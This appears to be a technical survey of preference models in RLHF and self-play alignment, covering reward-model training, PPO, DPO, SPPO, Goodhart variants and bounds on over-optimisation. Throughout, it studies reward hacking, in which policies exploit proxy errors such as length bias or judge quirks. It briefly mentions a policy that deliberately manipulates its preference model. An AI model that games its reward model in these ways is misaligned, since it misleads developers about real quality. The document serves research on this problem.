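# How the size of preference models affects over-optimisation in RLHF and self-play alignment

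## How preference models are trained and used, and what over-optimisation is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. In its first stage of training, the model learns only to continue text. Developers then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers. Good answers take more work to write than to compare, so in the next stage the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. A long training run produces too many answers for people to judge, so a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict people's choices and judges the answers in their place. The model being trained is called the policy, and the frozen copy from which it starts is called the reference policy.

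*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with human labour from about 40 contractors. The imitation stage used roughly 13,000 prompts, the comparisons another 33,000, and the final stage 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect preference model would often mispredict a single contractor's choice.

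### From a choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests acknowledging the delay politely and giving a reason; the other amounts to "just say you were busy". A labeller picks the polite one. The training record contains the prompt x, the winning answer y_w and the losing answer y_l, but not how much better the winner was or why.

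The usual way to learn from such records is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point 73%, a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the preference model so that the choices people made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

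−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point above the loser, but 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below, and the correction is then stronger.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a raw score of 3 means nothing on its own, and they shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also commits the model to a single ranking, so if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences.

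### Scores, pairs and written verdicts

A reward model, the standard type of preference model in RLHF, gives each answer a single score. A pairwise preference model takes two answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. Its outputs don't have to fit a single ranking, so it can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It takes more compute to run, because comparing every pair among sixteen answers requires 120 comparisons, while a reward model needs only sixteen scores.

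The remaining form is the generative judge, a language model that writes its verdict as text. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), the judge is prompted with criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness and must answer with only a 0 or 1, without explanation. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the judge first writes an assessment of two summaries. The researchers then feed that assessment back in and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "1" and "2". This method produces both a written verdict and a pairwise probability, so the forms overlap.

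A developer can steer a generative judge by rewording its prompt. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted their judge to favour shorter answers. The average length of the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens (word fragments) to about 40, while quality stayed above the starting point. The researchers also had to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, because such judges tend to favour an answer based on its position.

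### Training against a preference model

Every method of using a preference model moves the policy away from the reference policy, and KL divergence measures how far. Draw answers from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

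KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Identical policies have a divergence of 0 nats. If a reference policy gives two answers with equal probability and a new policy always gives the same one of them, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

In **best-of-n** sampling, the reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. No weights change. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the standard formula for the resulting KL divergence from the reference policy, KL = log n − (n−1)/n. This gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The divergence grows so slowly with n that Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in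 *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound. In the two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n. Beirami and colleagues also showed that, by the scores used to select it, the chosen answer can beat a fresh answer from the reference policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16.

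**Reinforcement learning** does change the weights, most often through an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy answers a prompt and the reward model scores the finished answer. A further network, the value model, estimates at each token what score to expect, so that the update can favour tokens that led to something better than expected. PPO also limits how much any one update can change the policy. The quantity it maximises is the score minus a penalty:

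R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Averaged over answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence, so it is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to stop the policy collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The choice of β varies widely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05 as the normal setting and 0.0325 with larger reward models. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping in their set-up, but warned that this might depend on other settings. They also found that PPO moves much further from the initial policy in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement,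 so KL values are not comparable between the two methods. GRPO, a newer variant of PPO, has no value model. Instead, it samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the penalised objective: the best possible policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Turned round, this expresses the score through the policy, as r = β log(π/π_ref) plus that constant. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the gap between two scores matters, so the constant cancels, leaving a loss with nothing in it but the two policies:

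−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

In its original, offline form, DPO minimises this loss over a fixed set of human comparisons. The loss does not depend on where the answers came from, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts as an advantage because developers can reuse answers from other models. The drawback is that the data stay fixed as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the over-optimisation of offline methods to this mismatch and to a constraint that weakens once the policy has moved far from the reference model.

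**Online DPO**, unlike offline DPO, uses a preference model during training. The current policy writes two answers, the preference model picks one, the DPO loss updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that many such methods are only partly online, since they collect their data in batches. Guo and colleagues compared online and offline DPO on summarisation, using a small policy and a much larger generative judge. The win rate of offline DPO over the starting model dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while that of online DPO kept rising and was ahead after step 4,000. Human raters preferred the best online policy in 64% of comparisons and the best offline one in 8%, with the rest tied. However, the offline runs learned from human labels and the online runs from the judge's, so the comparison does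 not isolate the effect of using fresh data.

**Self-play alignment** treats training as a two-player game in which a preference model compares answers from the same policy. The goal is a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time according to the preference model.

### When the score and the quality part company

Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy score, given by the preference model that the policy trains against, still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Suppose that labellers tend to pick the longer of two answers because it is usually more complete. A preference model that has learned to reward length will rank most of their pairs correctly. A policy trained against it first adds missing detail, and people approve. Then it adds repetition and padding, which raise the score but not people's approval. Over-optimisation is a case of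 Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Something close to the length example happens in practice. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions and ran PPO against it. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in score remained. On technical questions about half of the gain remained, so the effect is not always this extreme. They also trained a policy on the open-ended questions with a reward based only on nearness to a target length. Simulated raters preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Quality by this measure had still improved. The experiment shows the flaw in the proxy, but optimisation did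 not continue to the point where people would judge the answers worse.

Using an early version of their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies under progressively weaker KL penalties and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher reward scores went with worse summaries. The final reward model was still somewhat biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher 63% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76% of the time.

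Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of an online course on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting by which two measurements diverge. An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has learned to score highly, even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people want, so scoring it on new prompts will not reveal the problem.

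The two can occur together. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one preference model on each half, and used only one of them to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The two models gave the policy similar scores until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training scored it higher than the other. Comparing the scores can reveal errors learned from only one half of the data. If both models learn that longer is better, both will keep scoring padding highly. Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may fail in correlated ways.

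### Capacity, and what it might change

A preference model's capacity is what it can represent, and it depends mostly on parameter count. The output format matters too, since a model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent circular preferences. Capacity also depends on whether the model reasons before judging, because a model that writes out an assessment first does more computation before its verdict than one that outputs only a number.

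The amount and quality of the preference data affect some of the same measurements as model size. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model size raised static accuracy, the share of a fixed set of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. An experiment on model size therefore has to hold the data fixed, and it should hold the policy fixed too. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, value model and reward model the same size in each run, so the better summaries from their larger system cannot be attributed to its reward model alone.

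"A better preference model" can also mean one that improves final quality, stability or the turning point. Final quality is how good people find the final policy's answers. Stability is whether the run finishes without diverging or collapsing. The turning point is how far the policy can go, in nats, training steps or n, before true quality starts to fall. A developer who always stops early may see no difference in final quality between two preference models, even if one would have failed much sooner, and a late turning point is of little use if true quality is low even at its peak.

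Training can become unstable with both large and small models. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made the larger model less suitable as a starting point for the value model. Bai and colleagues had more trouble with small models and cut some runs short as they became unstable. They suspected that text from the small policies differed too much from the preference models' training data, which came from a 52-billion-parameter model. These are different problems, and neither shows when quality would have started to fall in a stable run.

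### The length-controlled win rate

Researchers who cannot pay human raters often report final quality on AlpacaEval 2.0. The policy and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer the benchmark's 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the policy's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge favours longer answers, which makes the raw win rate a poor way to detect over-optimisation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

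Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is, and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long. The baseline's range shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their training had exploited the judge's preferences.

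The correction only partly removes the effect of length. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still scored 21.6% when asked to be concise and 33.8% when asked to be detailed, so a gap of a few points between two policies whose answers differ greatly in length is weak evidence that one is better. The correction also does not remove the judge's other biases, such as favouring lists. Because the judge is itself a preference model, a policy trained against a proxy with similar faults can gain on this benchmark without giving people better answers.

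## Theory: how much an imperfect preference model can teach

In the simplest mathematical description of an imperfect preference model, the proxy score it gives an answer is X + Z, where X is the answer's true quality and Z is the preference model's error. Suppose that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero over the reference policy's answers. An answer with a high score is then probably good, but the error has probably raised its score too.

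### Why noise alone never makes quality fall

For normal variables, the expected quality of an answer with score s is s times the covariance between quality and score, divided by the variance of the score. The error is independent of quality, so the covariance is just Var(X), and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). This gives

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If a method picks answers only by their scores, its true gain is therefore the proxy gain times this fraction. Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately for noise of any shape, if its range is small enough.

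If Var(X) = 1 and the noise variance is also 1, half of the proxy gain is real. If the noise variance is 0.25, four fifths of the gain is real. With best-of-16 sampling, the noisier model's score rises by about 2.5 and true quality by 1.25, while the less noisy model's score rises by about 2.0 and true quality by 1.6. The better preference model's score rises less, so developers can't choose between preference models by comparing how much their scores rise.

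The fraction is always positive, so quality keeps rising however hard the developer selects. Letting the error depend on quality doesn't change this much if both remain normal. If quality and error have covariance C, the fraction becomes (Var(X) + C) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2C), which is negative only if C is below −Var(X). In that case the preference model ranks answers worse than chance, and quality falls from the start rather than rising first, because the relationship between score and quality is a straight line.

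Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied this correlated case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They proved that, among answers that score above a threshold, the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while average quality goes on rising. They call this benign, and it means a preference model can be close to useless at ranking the answers it scores highest even when no over-optimisation has occurred.

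### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the noise effect *regressional* Goodhart and distinguishes it from the extremal, causal and adversarial kinds.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes answers outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. One cause is a proxy that is too simple. Suppose that true quality is ℓ − 0.1ℓ², where ℓ is the length of the answer in hundreds of tokens, and that labellers saw only answers of 100 to 200 tokens. In that range, the straight line 0.7ℓ + 0.2 stays within 0.025 of the true curve. A policy trained against the line writes longer and longer answers. True quality peaks at 500 tokens and falls to zero at 1,000, where the line still gives a score of 7.2.

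A preference model that can represent curves could avoid this error, and Manheim and Garrabrant name underfitting as a common cause of extremal Goodhart in machine learning. But the model can learn the curve only if it shows up in the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.025 shifts the chance of preferring one answer by at most 0.6 percentage points, and distinguishing that from no shift would take about 25,000 comparisons. Extra capacity therefore helps little here without a lot of data or labelled answers from a wider range.

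The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship itself is different outside the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Fitting the calm-day readings more carefully would not reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

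*Causal* Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal share a cause. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but adding length does not add information. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their experiments. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims, as in the story of people breeding cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones. In RLHF, it would mean a policy that deliberately manipulates the preference model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

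"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in quality in its runs mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, and interprets the weakening of these effects with larger reward models as greater robustness. This is reasonable, but a curve of quality against KL divergence can't by itself identify the mechanism.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the usual defence against errors outside the familiar range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

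Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. Let the policy produce such answers once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score rises by at least 100, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.0001 × log(10¹⁴), or 0.003 nats. If the scores were normal with variance 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 5,000 nats. Large errors are less rare under a heavy tail, so making them more common adds less divergence, and as the errors get larger, the gain in average score grows faster than the divergence.

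In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 this policy answers exactly as the reference policy does, so average quality hardly changes. "Catastrophic" in the paper's title means that training achieves nothing, not that the answers become terrible. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence.

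If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality instead grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched automatically for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its outputs would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in score, too little to make the exploit worthwhile. A stronger search might still find a more effective one.

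Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error is not independent of quality. In one of their counterexamples, noise that varies with quality is enough to produce over-optimisation, even though the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is normal with variance 1. The preference model scores answers perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the scores of the mediocre answers in between. If a developer keeps only answers scoring above 0, their average quality is 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but it falls to 0.57 at a threshold of 2 and 0.34 at 3. At high thresholds, most of the answers kept are mediocre ones with large positive errors, because excellent answers are rarer.

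Dependence between error and quality can also make heavy tails worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm, and proved that the tail of the error decides which applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi later constructed a case in which the largest errors fall on the worst answers. Average quality starts at 1, and with one setting of their heavy-tailed error it drops to about 0.0025 among answers scoring above 20. In this example a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, so developers can't judge a preference model's safety by the tail of its error alone.

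### What a given amount of preference data can buy

A preference model learns about quality from a finite number of comparisons, and that limits the gain however the developer uses them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work with a large pool of possible answers, whose true qualities are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these answers relevant, and p is the chance that any one answer is relevant to a given prompt. M is the number of comparisons in the training data. K is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from the reference policy, in nats. The reference policy knows nothing about quality, and the policy's gain over it satisfies

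gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K comes from a general inequality on how far an average can shift when a distribution moves by K nats. Under the reference policy, quality is normal, and for any positive number t the inequality becomes

t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, leaves gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about answers that don't appear in them, so picking one of those is no better than following the reference policy. At best, the policy can pick the top relevant answer that appeared in the data. The largest of N normal values exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Adding 1 to the number of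 relevant answers, to account for the option of picking an unseen one, gives the second limit.

Take σ = 1, K = 10, p = 0.001 and M = 100,000. The KL budget alone would allow a gain of 4.5. But 2pM is 200 and log(201) is 5.3, so the bound is √10.6, or about 3.3. The amount of data sets this bound, so a KL budget above 5.3 nats doesn't raise it. Doubling the data to 200,000 comparisons raises the bound to only about 3.5, and it would take 11 million comparisons for the KL budget of 10 nats to become the tighter limit.

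Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can achieve a gain of the same order as the bound, even with noisy labels. The developer takes about √(2M) answers, compares every pair to rank them all, and chooses the best relevant one. This guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p = 0.001, that means at least 8 million comparisons, so only the upper bound applies in the example above.

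The formula does not include the preference model's parameter count. The bound covers every way of using the comparisons, so under the theory's assumptions a larger network can at best get closer to it. In the experiments, the same curve in M fitted proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But the theory leaves out a lot that matters for capacity. It assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, and p is only a rough stand-in for generalisation. Pretraining also gives a preference model information that did not come from labellers, such as whether a sum is correct. A real system could therefore exceed the bound.

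The formula also does not predict that quality will fall. In this model, the ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true quality given the data. Its average score then equals average true quality, so a larger KL budget can never reduce quality. Over-optimisation occurs only when the trained preference model differs from that ideal.

### Optimisation without limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a much more pessimistic result with a closely related model. They asked how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to maximise it safely. In their simplest case, only a small share of possible outcomes is safe and only a small share is attainable. The agent knows which outcomes are attainable, but the designer does not. The agent brings about the attainable outcome with the highest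 proxy score. Any one safe outcome the designer describes will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to list enough safe outcomes to include one the agent can attain.

The proxy needs at least D/p_att bits of information, where p_att is the chance that a given outcome is attainable and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the desired chance of safety and one with the chance that a random outcome is safe. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result half the time. The divergence is then 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. Grouping similar outcomes helps only if a group is easier to attain than a single outcome, and Marklund and colleagues argue that often it is not.

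They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that will beat the uninformed starting point. They count KL penalties and early stopping as ways of limiting optimisation. A chat policy a few nats from its reference policy is very different from an agent that knows its whole environment and maximises without restraint, so the catastrophe theorem describes a limiting case rather than ordinary RLHF. Even in ordinary RLHF, though, a larger preference model can't extract more bits from a set of labels than the labels contain, so any further information has to come from pretraining.

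### Why an accurate preference model can teach slowly

A training run also has a limited number of steps, and the policy may improve little in them even if the preference model is perfectly accurate. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt. PPO and similar methods use the differences between these scores to update the policy, so if all the answers score nearly alike, the policy barely changes.

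Their theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether the reward is the proxy or true quality. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by a thousand makes the bound ten times larger. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. Their proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

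Static accuracy depends only on ranking, so it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but its scores have almost no variance. For simplified policies with a separate parameter for every answer, Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost wholly inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one good answer a much higher score. Best-of-n is an exception because it uses only the ranking, so perfect accuracy is always optimal.

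The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose A and B are both good answers, and one reward model rewards only A while another rewards only B. A policy that sometimes generates A but almost never B learns quickly from the first model. It learns slowly from the second, because nearly everything it generates gets the same low score. The second model is better for a policy that sometimes generates B but almost never A.

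To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. They used another reward model, instead of human judgement, as the ground truth. Five of the reward models differed in the share of training prompts whose answers came from the starting policy rather than from an existing dataset. A sixth kept the ground truth's ranking but made the scores closer together. The researchers first put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred.

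| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy beat training on the ground truth. After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in true quality at 0.83, while accuracy on the two kinds of answers combined correlated at −0.40. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, and the squeezed one, which the researchers built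 to be accurate and slow, lowers the correlation for accuracy.

The advantage of high variance was also temporary. In longer runs against learned proxies, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given quality at a lower KL divergence.

Another experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. Which reward model produced the largest true gain depended on the policy. A 2-billion-parameter model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise correspondingly.

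### Where capacity could enter

A larger preference model could reduce the noise variance, which would raise the share of the proxy gain that is real. But part of the error comes from labeller disagreement and limited data, which a larger model does not remove. How much noise remains at each model size, with the data fixed, has to be measured. Even a large reduction in noise would improve final quality but would not help locate the turning point, because this kind of error never produces one.

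The turning point depends on the preference model's errors far from its training data and on how much those errors differ between good and bad answers. A larger model can represent the fact that extra length improves an answer only up to a point, and pretraining may have taught it that people dislike padding even if labellers saw none. But it could also fit the labelled range better and still extrapolate as badly as a smaller model. None of the theorems in this section relates parameter count to the tails of the error or to how the error depends on quality. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined differed in training as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

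A more capable preference model could raise or lower reward variance. It might raise it by separating answers that a small model scores alike, or lower it by correctly judging a policy's answers to be nearly equal, which would slow training. Larger models are also not always more accurate. Among the four public reward models, the one with 8 billion parameters scored 74.5 on RewardBench, a test of static accuracy, while models with 2 and 3 billion scored 88.4 and 90.9.

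Researchers have to train past an actual preference model's turning point to find where it is, in nats or training steps. They also need a measure of quality that does not share the preference model's errors.

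## Theory: what self-play alignment optimises and what its guarantees cover

The theory so far assumes that every answer has one true quality. Self-play alignment doesn't need this assumption, because it works directly with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Those probabilities can form a cycle even if each person ranks the answers consistently.

Suppose three equally large groups compare a brief, a detailed and a cautious answer. The first group ranks them brief, detailed, cautious. The second ranks them detailed, cautious, brief, and the third cautious, brief, detailed. Two thirds of people then prefer brief to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to cautious, and two thirds prefer cautious to brief. A reward model fits these comparisons best by scoring all three answers equally, which means predicting 50% for every pair. A pairwise preference model can output the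 correct two thirds for each pair.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that maximising a score can also turn small differences between groups into large differences in a policy's answers. If the first group makes up 34% of people and the others 33% each, the best-fitting scores put the brief answer slightly ahead, and a policy that maximises the score with no KL penalty gives only brief answers. They add that when no scores fit exactly, the best-fitting ones depend on which pairs were in the training data, while the probability that people prefer one given answer to another does not. A preference model fully avoids this dependence only if it is perfect and has unlimited data. A real one is still less accurate on kinds of answers it has rarely seen.

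Preference cycles may be rare in practice. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, examined PairRM, a pairwise preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that several self-play experiments use. PairRM's preferences formed a cycle in only 1.4% of triples of real model outputs, and the closest Bradley–Terry fit differed from its probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average. PairRM therefore behaves much like a reward model. People's preferences may still contain more cycles, which a small model may fail to learn.

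### The game and the Nash policy

Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that answer y beats answer y′ on a given prompt, and P(π ≻ π′) for the average of this probability when policy π writes the first answer and π′ the second. In the preference game, each of two players chooses a policy and tries to maximise its win rate against the other. The solution is

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

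The two players have the same options and the same aim, so π*, the Nash policy, wins at least half the time against every policy.

With three equal groups, the Nash policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Any answer played against this policy ties with itself, wins two thirds of the time against one of the others and wins one third of the time against the remaining one, which averages to 50%. If the first group grows to 34%, the Nash policy shifts only slightly, to 34% brief, 32% detailed and 34% cautious. When preferences do fit a single score, the Nash policy gives the highest-scoring answer, just as maximising the score would.

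A standard way to approach the Nash policy is the multiplicative-weights update. In each round, every answer's probability grows or shrinks according to how often it beats the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

Here η is the step size, and Z_t is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

### How SPPO turns the update into a loss

A language model can't apply this update directly, because it can write far too many answers to list and Z_t is a sum over all of them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned it into a loss that ordinary training can minimise. Their method is called SPPO. It begins by taking logarithms of both sides:

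log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

For any one answer, the left-hand side is easy to compute from the two policies. SPPO therefore samples answers from π_t and trains a new policy π_θ to make the two sides as nearly equal as possible, by minimising the average squared difference:

E[(log(π_θ(y) / π_t(y)) − η · P(y ≻ π_t) + log Z_t)²].

This leaves two unknowns. To estimate the win rate, the current policy writes K answers to each prompt, the preference model compares them with one another, and each answer's average result stands in for P(y ≻ π_t). For log Z_t, Wu and colleagues substitute η/2, which would be exact if every answer won half the time. The loss becomes

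E[(log(π_θ(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½))²],

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. With η = 10, an answer that wins 59% of the time has a target of 0.9, which means becoming e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as likely.

SPPO gives each answer its own target, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing answers. DPO training can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's log-probability falls further.

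Self-play alignment optimises a win rate in place of the reward score used in RLHF, and this win rate changes whenever the policy changes. Because the win rate lies between 0 and 1, errors in it can't have the heavy tails that make a KL penalty useless.

### Which policy the guarantee is about

Wu and colleagues proved that if the policy can carry out each update exactly, the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the Nash policy as T grows. They measure this with the duality gap, which is the best win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. A gap of 0.4 means the strongest opponent beats the policy 70% of the time. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

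To use the average policy, a developer would have to store all T policies and pick one at random for each answer. Developers instead keep one policy, usually the last, and Wu and colleagues reported results for only three rounds. The last policy may be far from the average. In the earlier example, a policy might start by giving the brief answer 50% of the time and the detailed and cautious answers 25% each. Under the multiplicative-weights update with η = 10, it gives the cautious answer 70% of the time after three updates, the detailed answer 88% of the time after six, and the brief answer 95% of the time after ten. The policy keeps shifting because each answer becomes more common by beating the one before it and then loses to the next.

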